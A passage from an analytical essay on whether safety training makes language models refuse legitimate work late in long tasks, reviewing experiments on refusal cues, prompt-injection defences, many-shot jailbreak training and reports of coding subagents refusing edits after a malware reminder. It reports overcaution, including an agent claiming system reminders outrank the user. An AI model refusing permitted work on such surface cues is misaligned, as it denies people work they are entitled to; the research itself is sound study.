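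Finally, what looks like a refusal may come from a separate filter, which many products run over a model's inputs and outputs. Such a filter might block the billing task because the file contains strings that look like stolen keys. Filters can wrongly block text of any length. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a researcher reported being blocked after entering "Hello", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* adds that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and that Claude Code emitted an event called "model_refusal_fallback" when they did. An event like this in the log suggests that a filter intervened. Without one, the surest test is to give the model the same text with the filter off, which usually only the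 developer can do.

### How a constant refusal rate adds up

A model can refuse more long tasks than short ones simply because long tasks have more steps. Suppose it has the same small chance, h, of refusing at every step, whatever the length of its context. To finish a task of n steps, it has to get through all of them without refusing, so the chance that it stops somewhere is:

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − h)^n

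| Chance of refusing at each step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 87% |

If a model refused at 0.1% of steps regardless of context length, a developer who plotted refusals per task would still see them rise ninefold between 20-step and 200-step tasks. The comparison of a short and a long version of the same task, described earlier, avoids this problem only if both versions have the same number of steps. A fair way to lengthen the billing task would be to use longer files rather than add steps.

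False warnings could produce the same pattern. Suppose one step in 500 brings a false warning, and each warning independently stops Gemini 3 Flash at the rate *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* measured for the prompt in use. With the ordinary prompt, the model would stop about 4% of 200-step tasks. With the caution-first prompt, it would stop about 29% of 200-step tasks but only 3% of 20-step tasks.

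The per-step refusal rate is better evidence of a length cue. It is the chance that the model refuses at a given step, given that it has not refused before. Two models might each attempt 1,000 harmless tasks of 200 steps. If the first has a constant rate of 0.1%, it stops about 95 tasks in the first 100 steps and 86 in the next 100. If the second has a rate of 0.02% in the first half and 0.18% in the second half, it stops about 20 tasks and then about 160. Both stop about 18% of their tasks, but only the second model becomes more likely to refuse as a task goes on.

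The refusal rate per step can rise even if the model does not respond to length, because late steps more often involve live systems or access keys, which a model might refuse to touch at any point. Mixing different kinds of tasks can also hide a real effect of length. The tasks the model is most inclined to refuse stop early, so those still running at step 150 are mostly ones it finds acceptable. The overall rate may then stay flat or fall even if the model grows more cautious within every task.

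### Reports from deployed systems

The best-documented refusals in legitimate agent work began with an inserted warning. In April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that subagents, helper agents that take on part of a job, read a few files and then refused to edit them. Rentier Digital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, a blog post collecting these complaints, traces them to a warning that Claude Code attached to every file an agent read. The warning said that the file might contain malware, included instructions to check for it, and ended with "You MUST refuse to improve or augment the code." One developer counted 10,040 copies of the warning in 32 days, none attached to actual malware.

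Anthropic presumably meant the last sentence to apply only to malware. But in one report, three of five subagents working on the same code change refused, and one explained that system reminders took precedence over the user's instructions. The user who complained on Hacker News said agents had quit even after concluding that a file was safe.

The reminder is very likely the trigger, since its last sentence, read literally, forbids the edit. Training may have contributed. Rentier Digital argues that Opus 4.7, the model released that month, follows instructions more literally than its predecessor and so no longer infers the missing "if". This is plausible, but Rentier Digital acknowledges that Anthropic has not confirmed it. Rentier Digital also claims, without testing it, that context length helps determine which agents refuse. The refusals typically came around the third or fourth file,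 which is early for a length cue. Each file also added another copy of the reminder, so longer sessions gave the model more chances to misread it.

Another complaint in the same post suggests that a filter was the cause. A user authorized to look for security flaws reported that work that ran on April 15 failed on April 17, after Anthropic introduced new cybersecurity safeguards. The user was running the older Opus 4.6 on both days. If the model had not changed, its training cannot explain the difference, but this is one person's account.

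In Claude's chat product, Anthropic's software used conversation length to trigger a reminder. According to the website Noqta, this "Long Conversation Reminder" repeats instructions about the user's wellbeing once a conversation passes a certain number of tokens. The software counted the tokens, and the model only had to follow the instructions. UX Magazine's *The long conversation problem*, a hostile account, says the reminder told Claude to be less enthusiastic, look for flaws in the user's thinking and watch for symptoms of mental illness. The evidence that the reminder existed is fairly good, because users could see Claude receive it in its displayed reasoning. It is also the most likely reason for Claude to grow colder late in a conversation, although neither article compares the same conversations with and without it.

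Claude sometimes tells people mid-session to drink water or go to bed, and the cause of this habit is less clear. The advice only nudges people to stop, but it can interrupt legitimate work much as a refusal does. Noqta blames the system prompt and the long-conversation reminder. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the habit "a bit of a character tic" and hoped to fix it in future models. That suggests the cause is in training, since Anthropic could change a prompt without waiting for a new model. Some users got the advice after only a brief coding session, so length can't be the whole explanation.

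Software faults can also affect only one stage of a session. An Anthropic engineering post describes a Claude Code bug that occurred only in stale sessions and took the company more than a week to find. Users could easily mistake such a fault in the surrounding software for a change in the model, although this bug was not a case of over-refusal.

Outsiders can rarely settle such questions because they don't see everything the model receives. Anthropic's *System prompts* includes one version of the core prompt for each current model. That version is used in some chats with web search turned off, and the page notes that other chats use unpublished versions. Updates to these prompts don't apply to the API, which developers use to access the model directly. A user could rerun a long conversation through the API. If Claude's suspicion disappeared, the app's prompt or reminders would be the likely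 cause. If it persisted, training would be a stronger candidate, but confirming that would require comparing Claude with the model before its safety training.

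## How safety training picks up surface cues

The invented set of 10,000 episodes rewards a model for judging by length, but a model doesn't necessarily learn every rule that its training would reward. For safety training to cause refusals late in legitimate work, five things have to be true:

1. Long examples in the safety data call for refusal more often than short ones.
2. The model has some internal signal of how long its context is or how many turns have passed.
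3. Training favours simple features that predict the right response over complicated ones that predict it better.
4. The rest of the model's training does not remove the rule.
5. The rule still operates on legitimate tasks after release.

An argument with five premises can fail even when each one looks likely. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, all five would be true only about 33% of the time.

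Researchers have shown similar failures with other cues, such as a question's position in a prompt, the first word of a request and the formatting around it. None of the experiments in this section varies context length while keeping the task the same, so they support the argument about length only by analogy.

### Does length predict refusal in the training data?

Safety datasets can contain strong accidental patterns. In VLGuard, only unsafe queries begin with "share", and Chen and colleagues found that over 80% of safe queries begin with "what". In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) report that safety filters separate from the model rely on a cue when it nearly always accompanies one label in their training data, and much less when the data are more varied.

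Length can become a cue for refusal because of how developers gather training examples. To teach a model to notice hazards late in a task, they have to build long hazardous trajectories, but they often take the harmless examples from existing collections of short requests.

However, length is much easier to check than an opening word that nobody thought to count, because a developer can measure the tokens in every example and see the imbalance. The safety examples are also only part of the training data. Suppose the developer mixes the 10,000 episodes with 90,000 ordinary tasks that the model should complete, 36,000 of which are long. Refusal is then right for 9% of the long examples and 2% of the short ones. Length still predicts refusal, but a model that refused every long task would be wrong about ten times as often as it was right.

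A model trained on this mixture is therefore unlikely to learn the blanket rule. It could still learn a narrower one, such as refusing when a task is long and involves access keys, if few of the ordinary long tasks involve keys. The narrower rule is the more plausible problem in practice, and a developer who only counted tokens would not notice the pattern in the data that leads to it.

### Can a model tell how long its context is?

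A language model needs information about word order to tell "the new system replaced the old one" from the reverse. Chat software also puts markers around each message, so a long conversation contains many of them, and an agent's context may include step numbers and timestamps. A model could use this information to estimate the length of its context, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

Researchers can look for the model's estimate of context length with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They would run the model on contexts of many lengths and train the probe to predict the length. If the probe also worked on new texts, the activations would contain information about length, but the model's refusals might not depend on it. To test whether they do, the researchers would have to change the length signal inside the model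 without changing the text, and check whether refusals changed.

There is some indirect behavioural evidence that models can detect context length. In the two-question experiment by Li and colleagues, the trained models refused the second question far more often, so they must have been able to tell the two apart. But the prompts labelled the questions "Question 1" and "Question 2", so the models could do this by reading the labels. The experiment doesn't show that they could tell 20,000 tokens of code and logs from 120,000.

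If the training data contain only short chats and very long agent tasks, a model might need only a rough sense of length to use it as a cue for refusal. But the model could instead learn to recognise agent tasks, which differ from chats in many ways besides length. It would then also refuse too often in short agent tasks, and adding harmless padding to a chat would not make it refuse more.

### Why training favours easy cues

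Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, and the direction and size of each step depend on the model's errors. Researchers have described two tendencies that result from this. Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn easily computed features first, even when more complicated features predict the answer better. Gradient starvation occurs when an easy feature already gets most of the examples right. The remaining errors are small, so training gives the model little push to learn anything else. (The gradient is the calculation that sets each step.)

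Length could become such a cue in the 10,000 episodes. In standard training on a two-way choice, the push from each example is the gap between the model's probability of refusing and the correct value, which is 1 for a hazardous task and 0 for a benign one. A model that starts at 50% for everything gets a push of 0.5 from each of the 4,000 long episodes, or 2,000 in total. If it then learns from length alone to refuse long tasks with a probability of 90%, the 3,600 hazardous long episodes push by 0.1 each and the 400 benign ones by 0.9 each, for a total of 720. The model then has 64% less push to learn from the content of the long tasks.

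Half of the remaining gradient comes from the 400 benign episodes. Without them, the model could refuse every long task with near certainty, and the gradient would fall almost to zero. Including some benign long examples therefore makes gradient starvation partial rather than severe.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *DeShortcut-Align* while training reasoning models to be safe. Their form of reinforcement learning compares a group of answers to each request and strengthens those that score above the group's average. They tracked reward, over-refusal and the "template gap", which is the drop in the model's rate of safe responses to harmful requests when they removed the formatting markers that normally surround a message.

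Liu and colleagues divide the training into three phases. In the first 40 steps, reward rose quickly, over-refusal rose and the template gap widened, which suggests that the model was linking refusal to the formatting. From step 40 to step 100, the gap narrowed but over-refusal kept rising. They interpret this as a shift towards refusing based on sensitive words, such as "exploit". After step 100, reward levelled off near its maximum and the training signal shrank sharply, which left little pressure on the model to learn what users intended.

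The measurements fit this account but don't establish it. Over-refusal could also rise while the template gap narrows if the model were learning to refuse almost everything. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did refuse 94% of the harmless requests. The weak signal at the end also has a simpler explanation. When every answer in a group gets full marks, none is above average, so training has nothing to strengthen, whichever features the model uses. Liu and colleagues call the resemblance to gradient starvation an analogy.

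Their remedy has three parts. They first hide one word of a harmful request at a time and measure how much the probability of refusal changes. They then have another model write harmless requests that keep the most influential words, and they penalise refusals of these requests. Finally, they train the model to give the same safe answer when it cannot attend to the formatting markers. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model under reinforcement learning, averaged over several tests. The template gap is in percentage points, and safe responses are measured with the normal formatting.

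| Training | Harmless requests refused | Template gap | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 1.2 | 46.4% |
| Standard | 74.3% | 6.5 | 99.9% |
| With harmless requests only | 28.7% | 12.9 | 98.4% |
| With formatting step only | 70.0% | 2.6 | 99.3% |
| With both | 31.0% | 3.6 | 97.1% |

The harmless requests account for nearly all of the drop in over-refusal, but used alone they doubled the template gap. Once sensitive words no longer predicted refusal, the model apparently relied more on formatting. Even in the combined method, the gap rose to about 65 early in training before the formatting step brought it down. A developer who balanced token counts could face the same problem if the number of turns or the share of tool output still predicted refusal.

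In a comparison that used supervised fine-tuning without the formatting step, almost two-thirds of the drop in over-refusal came from adding harmless requests of this general kind, rather than from choosing which words they kept. Over-refusal fell from 48.7% to 35.3% when the requests kept random words and to 28.0% when they kept the most influential words. However, keeping random words reduced safety more. The rate of safe responses fell from 90.2% to 80.2% with random words and to 85.9% with the most influential words.

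Only part of this remedy would work for length. A developer can add harmless long tasks but has no particular tokens to hide, because every token contributes to the length.

Simplicity bias favours length as a cue only when length is easier to use than the content. Tests by Fu and colleagues showed that models already handle openly harmful requests well in long contexts, so they gain little from attending to length in those cases. The bias towards length should be strongest when the hazard is subtle or split into fragments, so length-targeted training most needs to cover such hazards.

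### Two harmless questions in one prompt

The study by Li and colleagues comes closest to the problem of length because it tests whether a model distrusts later text. They compared the original Llama 3 and Mistral models with versions trained to resist prompt injection using StruQ or SecAlign. StruQ ranks instruction fields above data fields, and SecAlign builds on this by adding preference training.

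Li and colleagues took 1,204 questions from MMLU, 100 from GPQA, which covers expert-level science, and 30 from AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. They paired them at random within each collection, so the second questions should have been no harder than the first. The table gives the refusal rates for the first and second question in each pair.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
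| Llama 3, original | 0.5% → 4% | 0% → 8% | 0% → 7% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6% → 90% | 14% → 66% | 0% → 13% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 4% → 34% | 4% → 50% | 0% → 20% |
| Mistral, original | 3% → 2% | 24% → 16% | 0% → 0% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2% → 62% | 14% → 34% | 0% → 40% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1% → 90% | 6% → 74% | 0% → 33% |

The pattern appears in both models, with both defences and on all three collections, although the 30 AIME problems make only 15 pairs. Li and colleagues attribute it to training data in which attacks usually come late in the prompt. A model can do well on such data by rejecting whatever comes last.

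The most striking figure, 90% for Llama 3 with StruQ, is one of the hardest to interpret. According to the paper's appendix, the Llama 3 prompts put the first question in the user's message and the second in a separate field called "input". If this is the data field, as the name suggests, StruQ has trained the model not to follow instructions there, so the refusals may depend on the second question's field rather than its position. They would still be mistakes, because the system message includes an instruction to answer both questions, but they would not show that the model refuses questions because they come later in the prompt.

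The Mistral results avoid this problem because both questions are in the same block of text. Mistral still refused the second MMLU question 62% of the time with StruQ and 90% of the time with SecAlign, so the field cannot explain the whole effect.

Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that the training taught the model to give one short answer and stop. Li and colleagues counted a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer, so a model that answered the first question and then stopped would count as refusing the second. They also found that Llama 3 wrote much shorter outputs after StruQ training. They see this as a sign of suppressed reasoning, but it could equally be a sign that the model had learned to stop after one short answer.

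A follow-up test with Mistral leaves both explanations open. The researchers put five MMLU questions in each of 173 prompts. The StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onwards, while the original's stayed steady. The drop could occur because the model discounts later text or because it stops after its first answer. Asking for the answers in reverse order could distinguish between these explanations. If the model was stopping early, most of the missing answers would now be to the first question.

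Neither explanation involves total length. The first and second questions share a prompt, which is short for agent work. The study suggests that training against attacks can make a model much less likely to complete harmless work that comes later, though the reason is uncertain.

Li and colleagues also tested for trigger words, which are words common in attacks, such as "override". Their results are weaker than their claim that a single trigger word raises refusals by 40–50% in both fine-tuned models and separate filters. No fine-tuned model's rate rose by more than 16 percentage points, and only two of the five filters reached the claimed range. Each prompt contained three trigger words, and the fine-tuned models had to say whether a prompt was an attack, not carry out a task. Even for LakeraGuard, the filter with the largest rise, removing the trigger words lowered false alarms only from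 58.5% to 47.7%, so something else about the prompts must have caused most of them.

### Would other training remove the cue?

Developers also train agents on ordinary long tasks, such as fixing software until it passes its tests. A model that refuses at step 150 of such a task gets no reward, so this training discourages models from treating length as a reason to refuse. This is the best reason to doubt that safety training on long contexts teaches them to do so.

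Reinforcement learning should correct mistaken refusals of long tasks strongly at first, then more weakly as refusals become rarer. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at each long coding task and refuses in 12% of attempts. About 64% of the tasks will include at least one refusal, and training can then favour the attempts that finished. At a refusal rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of the tasks would include a refusal for training to discourage.

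It also matters whether ordinary tasks resemble the ones the model has learned to refuse. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this with short requests in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They took a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything and fine-tuned it to refuse harmful requests. The training data also included about 22,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Afterwards, the model refused 96% of school mathematics problems, up from none.

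The researchers then replaced the Alpaca examples with just 248 harmless requests adapted from the harmful ones. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents, for example, became a request about opening it legally. After training with these matched examples, the model refused only 1% of the mathematics problems. Refusals on a set of general user questions fell from 57% to 21%, compared with 5% before training. No test in this experiment ended with fewer refusals than before training, although Xue and colleagues write that their method achieves this. The matched examples also made the model somewhat less safe, as it complied with 8% of harmful requests in one test, compared with 1% after training with Alpaca.

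One model refused 96% of school mathematics problems even after training on 22,000 helpful answers, but similar training does not always cause so many refusals. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals. These models refused between 28% and 66% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful, whereas the Llama 3 model in the other study refused nearly all of the difficult OR-Bench prompts. The outcome probably depends on details such as how heavily the training weights refusals.

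Xue and colleagues found a different pattern when they used reinforcement learning with the same Alpaca examples. The model refused no mathematics problems but still refused 98% of the difficult OR-Bench prompts. The general examples seem to have prevented refusals of ordinary tasks while leaving the model overcautious about anything that resembled the harmful requests. With matched examples, the OR-Bench refusal rate fell to 57%.

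If length behaves in the same way, training on ordinary long tasks would remove a general tendency to refuse in long contexts. An agent could then finish a long coding job but still refuse a permitted key rotation at the end of one, because few of its ordinary tasks involved access keys. The order of training may also matter, because if safety training comes last, no later stage will correct the tendency to refuse.

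### From training examples to ordinary work

When training changes a model's response to one prompt, it also changes the responses to related prompts. Lu, Xu and colleagues describe this effect with a formula for how training on a prompt x affects a different prompt x′:

change in P(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how far the model's outputs for two prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way. If K is large, teaching the model to refuse one prompt makes it more likely to refuse the other. The researchers estimated K for small samples of harmful prompts, harmless prompts that look harmful, and ordinary prompts. K was high between the harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes and stayed high throughout fine-tuning, so training the model to refuse the harmful prompts kept making it more likely to refuse the lookalikes too.

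Some of the effect extended to ordinary prompts. In a small Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters), the refusal probability for a request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. This figure is the total probability the model assigned to a list of refusal phrases, not a count of actual refusals, and it comes from one prompt. The average probability also rose across 300 general prompts, so the increase was not limited to the hurricane request.

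To limit the spread, the researchers preceded safety training with a stage that pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes. This raised the share of OR-Bench prompts that a larger Qwen model answered from 34% to 71%, while its safety score fell only from 95% to 94%. Training on the same harmless prompts in the ordinary way raised the share to only 53%.

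In the billing migration, the hazardous and benign versions share 149 steps, so K between them is probably very high. Training on the hazardous version alone could easily make the model refuse the benign one. That refusal would not prove that the model had learned a length cue, because the two versions also share their files, tools and purpose. A length cue would also raise refusals in long tasks on unrelated subjects.

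Xue and colleagues found that safety training made their Llama 3 model refuse many more harmless requests, especially those that resembled the harmful ones used in training. The model refused 4% of closely matched harmless requests before training on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, and 71% after. For looser versions that dropped many of the original details, refusals rose from 2% to 45%.

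Chen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model can learn to refuse in response to an irrelevant cue. They rewrote safe queries to begin with "Share" and tested a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, which takes images and text. Before safety training, the model refused 0.4% of the queries in either form. After training on VLGuard, it refused 4.5% of the originals and 91.8% of the rewritten versions. The same subtraction as for length gives an excess of 87.3 percentage points. When they hid the word "Share" from the trained model in some queries, the probability of refusal fell, which supports their view that the word itself was responsible.

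The cue also weakened refusals of harmful queries. Attacks using three rewritten versions of each harmful query, all beginning with "What", succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the original queries. The length rule in the 10,000 episodes also fails on both harmless and harmful queries.

Chen and colleagues avoided most of the unnecessary refusals by removing the refusal labels. They used unlearning, which trains a model to lose harmful knowledge instead of teaching it to refuse. With their two unlearning methods, the same LLaVA model refused only 8% and 12% of the queries beginning with "Share". But with the first method, 94% of the responses to harmful queries were irrelevant text. That may be acceptable in a chat, but it would cause problems if an agent did it halfway through a billing migration.

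Length may be a weaker cue for refusal than "Share" was. In VLGuard, no safe query began with "Share", whereas even a badly balanced set of long tasks may include some benign ones. Legitimate long tasks also vary in subject, tools and style, which gives a model many other features to respond to. Agents may also run for much longer in use than in safety training, and a model that learned the cue from examples of 100,000 tokens might apply it more strongly at 500,000, or not at all.

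## What long contexts do to refusal

Lengthening a task with harmless text can change a model's refusal rate by tens of percentage points, but some models refuse more and others refuse less. Most studies that vary length measure refusals of harmful tasks, so their figures can't be used to calculate how many extra refusals of harmless tasks training adds specifically at long lengths.

### Padding an agent's task

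Hadeliya and colleagues ran the most direct test of how context length affects agents. They used 44 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools, along with some of its benign tasks. The harmful tasks covered eight categories, including fraud and disinformation. They chose the easiest wording, which names the first tool to call and lists the steps, so that the padding would be the main obstacle.

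The padding ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and came in four kinds: random tokens, passages of fiction, reference material on the task's general subject, and descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them. The researchers put it just before or just after the task description, but the refusal rates they report are for random tokens placed after the task. Another language model, which did not see the padding, judged whether the agent had refused.

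| Model | Context limit (tokens) | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to about 10% or 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high |

The paper gives conflicting figures for Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens. The abstract gives about 10%, but the results section reports that the rate halved, which would make it about 40%. Either figure is a large drop, but that doesn't mean the model carried out more harmful tasks, because its score on benign tasks had fallen to zero by then. A model that can no longer do a harmless task may neither refuse a harmful one nor complete it.

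GPT-4.1-nano comes closer to the pattern a length cue would produce. But as its refusals rose, its score on benign tasks also halved, from 80% to 40%, which suggests it was losing ability. Hadeliya and colleagues argue from this that refusals alone can't explain why its scores on harmful tasks fell. The argument works only if the model did not also refuse more benign tasks. Refusing 40% of them would have lowered its benign score to roughly 48% with no loss of ability. The paper charts benign refusals against padding length but doesn't give the rates in the text, although these rates matter most for over-refusal. It does say that Grok 4 Fast may refuse even benign tasks.

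Padding with random tokens is another problem. It fills the context with unconnected fragments in several languages, some in capitals, and a model might refuse because the input looks corrupted or hostile. A real agent's context is more likely to contain code and logs. Measuring refusal rates with fiction as padding would help separate the effect of length from the effect of strange text.

GPT-4.1-nano also refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000. If it treated length as a sign of danger, it should have refused at least as often at the longer length, unless all its responses had become inconsistent by then. Hadeliya and colleagues suspected a cause other than safety training but did not test for one. They used the models through commercial services and could not rule out that the providers' filters affected the results.

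In GPT-4.1-nano, refusals of tasks involving financial fraud and illegal activities began to jump at around 50,000 tokens, earlier than in other categories. This is consistent with a narrow cue, in which length matters only when the subject is sensitive. But with 44 tasks in eight categories, each category has only five or six tasks, so one or two unusual tasks could produce the pattern.

Most refusals came straight after the task description, and only a small share came after the agent had used a tool. The context in this design is already long when the agent starts, so a cue based on tokens could cause an immediate refusal, while a cue based on steps would take effect later. But a model should refuse a harmful task immediately anyway, so only the benign tasks could distinguish these explanations. The share of delayed refusals grew with padding, especially in Grok 4 Fast. Hadeliya and colleagues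 interpret this as a sign that the model was slower to recognise harm. Safe responses to harmful requests also became less common on average in Fu and colleagues' long contexts, so any learned cue for refusal would have to outweigh a tendency in the other direction.

### Harmless questions at half a million tokens

Eliav measured refusal rates on harmless material by asking five models false-premise questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate rose to 90% at 128,000 tokens. Other models' rates also rose, but at longer contexts. Gemini Flash declined 4% of the questions at 128,000 tokens, 35% at 256,000 and 25% at 512,000, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 79% at 512,000.

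At 128,000 tokens, one model declined almost every question and another answered almost every one. The number of tokens therefore doesn't have a fixed effect on refusals, and something about each model must determine where refusals start to rise. It could be training or how well the model reads long inputs. The models didn't become more likely to accept the false statements as their contexts grew, so they were not simply getting worse at spotting them. The format of the reference work also affected refusals, and the format that caused the most differed from model to model.

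This is good evidence that refusals of harmless questions can rise steeply with context length, but weak evidence about the effect of safety training. Declining to answer a question about a fictional star system has little to do with hazards, and Eliav did not compare the models with versions without safety training.

### More turns and more tools

Padding lengthens a context without adding steps. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* includes a comparison that varies the number of turns instead. Eight models received harmful AgentHarm tasks in two settings. In one, the researchers looked only at the model's first response. In the other, the model worked over several turns until the task ended, and the researchers counted the share of tasks that ended in a refusal.

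The single-turn and multi-turn refusal rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average. Four of the eight models refused more often in the multi-turn test, and the other four refused less often. Llama 3.1 8B had by far the largest difference, refusing 7.5% of tasks in the single-turn test and 31.6% in the multi-turn test. Without it, the average difference is 3.8 points. Llama 3.1 8B was also the weakest agent. When it used the harmful tool, it met all the task's criteria only 6% of the time, so some of its late refusals may have come from difficulty with the task.

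The researchers warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because the prompts and tool descriptions also differed. If those had been identical, a model that refused in its first response would normally have counted as refusing in both tests, so the multi-turn rate should not have been lower. It was lower in four models, by up to 7 points, which suggests that the other differences affected the results. They could easily explain the smaller rises in the other models too. Only the rise in Llama 3.1 8B on harmful tasks is large enough to suggest that turns had an effect.

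A more careful part of the same study changed the setting from chat to agent work one step at a time. Telling a model that it was an autonomous agent had little effect on how often it refused. Showing it the tools, while still asking for an answer in prose, lowered its refusal rate by 9 to 55 percentage points. Asking it to use the tools lowered the rate further, and both drops occurred before any tool output had entered the context.

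An agent with tools may start a task less inclined to refuse than the same model in a chat. Comparing short chats with long agent tasks could therefore miss a real effect of length, because tools would lower refusals while length raised them. To isolate the effect of length, the short and long versions of a task need the same tools.

The researchers also examined the models' activations. With tools present, they could still use the activations to distinguish harmful requests from benign ones fairly well. But among requests that looked equally harmful by this measure, the models refused less often in the tool setting. The tools seem to have raised the level of apparent harm at which a model refuses, while leaving its ability to detect harm largely intact. A length cue could instead lower that level as the context grows. Researchers could look for this by repeating the measurement at several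 context lengths. The study can't identify which stage of training produced the change it found.

A refusal count can mislead if it ignores why a model refused. In one study, when models received benign tasks without the tools to perform them, 44.5% of Gemma 4 12B's responses cited only the missing tools. The researchers separated these responses from safety refusals, but a judge that ignored the reason could count them together. Some of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals under padding might also have been about missing tools or an unclear task, if the model lost track of either among 200,000 random tokens.

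### Harmful text among retrieved documents

Long contexts also contain more material that could look dangerous. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tests how these documents affect refusals. Its RAGRefuse benchmark pairs harmful and benign questions with three, five or seven short passages and varies which passages are harmful. For example, a benign question about evaluating chest pain might come with two ordinary medical passages and one about a forged certificate.

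Any refusal of a benign question counted as over-refusal, whatever the passages contained. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the benign questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Harmless passages alone had little effect on Llama's refusals, but placing one harmful passage between two harmless ones doubled the rate. With the pattern of passages held fixed, increasing their number from three to seven led to about 20–25% more refusals.

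That last figure could reflect either length or the amount of harmful text, because an all-harmful bundle that grows from three passages to seven also contains more harmful passages. Maskey and colleagues attribute the increase to the amount of harmful text. Comparing bundles of three, five and seven harmless passages would isolate the effect of length, but their main text gives no separate rates for those. Even seven passages of a few steps each make a very short context compared with those in agent work. The rates for individual arrangements are also imprecise, because the test set has 263 benign questions spread over 15 arrangements, or about 18 for each.

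The prompt may have caused some of the refusals by telling the model to use only the information in the passages. If every passage described a crime and the question was about securing an application, a model following this instruction might have to say that it couldn't answer. The judge had a category for indirect refusals, which could include such replies. Replacing the harmful passages with harmless ones on an unrelated subject could show whether the model refused out of suspicion or because it lacked the information.

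The results still matter for long agent tasks because an agent that reads 150 files is more likely to come across an alarming passage than one that reads five, and the passage may stay in its context for the rest of the task. If refusals rise with length, the cause could be the content of the accumulated text rather than the number of tokens. In the billing migration, an old incident report about stolen access keys might be enough to make the agent refuse a permitted key rotation. Replacing the report with harmless text of the same length would show whether it caused the refusal.

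Maskey and colleagues largely reversed the effect without retraining. They averaged the model's activations separately for benign questions it had answered and benign questions it had refused, then shifted its activations towards the average for answered questions as it generated text. Over-refusal in the Llama model fell to 4.3%. However, they chose the settings using examples from the test set, which tends to make results look better than they are. The results table also covers only benign questions, so it doesn't show how many harmful questions the shifted model answered.

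### Training against long attacks

The experiments described so far all test finished models. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on long hazardous examples and compared it with the original. Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack that fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant misbehaves, to get the real model to continue the pattern. The training set had about 4,000 examples. In the attacks, the correct final response was a refusal or, where the invented assistant had been insulting the user, a polite answer.

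The training data also included number puzzles and ordinary conversations of length 1 to 40, so the model saw harmless examples at many lengths. But length still helped predict whether an example was an attack. For each length, the data included 24 attacks from each of two collections but only 12 conversations, and the attacks ranged from 8 to 65 invented exchanges. If conversation length also counts exchanges, anything shorter than 8 was harmless and, apart from the puzzles, anything longer than 40 was an attack.

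On the longest attacks that reliably fit the model's 8,192-token window, the training raised the share of appropriate responses to at least 96%, from between 3% and 79% depending on the data and the judge. Over-refusal also fell significantly on 200 OR-Bench prompts that look harmful but aren't. But each of those prompts is a single request, so the test could not detect a cue that triggers refusal only in long conversations.

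Ackerman and Panickssery tested long harmless conversations in two ways. First, they had two language models judge whether each response was appropriate. On sequences of unrelated harmless exchanges, the trained and original models scored within a point of each other. On real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, the trained model scored 88% and the original 93% with one judge, and 69% and 78% with the other. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the second ranges from a 21-point fall to a 3-point rise.

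These scores are weak evidence about over-refusal in any case. The judges were told to consider only whether a response went against typical safety training, and a needless refusal could easily pass that test.

In the second test, the judges saw both models' responses and picked the more appropriate one. In long harmless conversations, they preferred the original model 52–59% of the time and the trained one 18–23% of the time. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to style, because the trained model wrote fewer lists and explained less. The examples they print support this explanation. When asked about heating a home cheaply, for instance, the trained model still answered, but more briefly. They suggest that a larger and more varied set of harmless conversations would fix the problem, and recommend investigating it before anyone uses the method in a product.

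The training changed how the model behaved late in harmless conversations, and the judges liked the result less. It is unknown whether the model also refused more often, because the paper has no count of refusals in those conversations and no breakdown by length. The researchers could probably get both by running a refusal judge on the responses they already have.

### LongSafety and its short control

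Mianqiu Huang and colleagues (2024) built a training set with much longer examples, about 17,000 of them averaging 40,900 tokens. It is called LongSafety, like the benchmark described earlier. In one of its eight tasks, 10 to 30 ordinary conversations come before one that concerns safety, so the sensitive part always follows a long harmless stretch. The medical and legal tasks pair long reference material with real answers rather than refusals, which should weaken any link between length and refusal.

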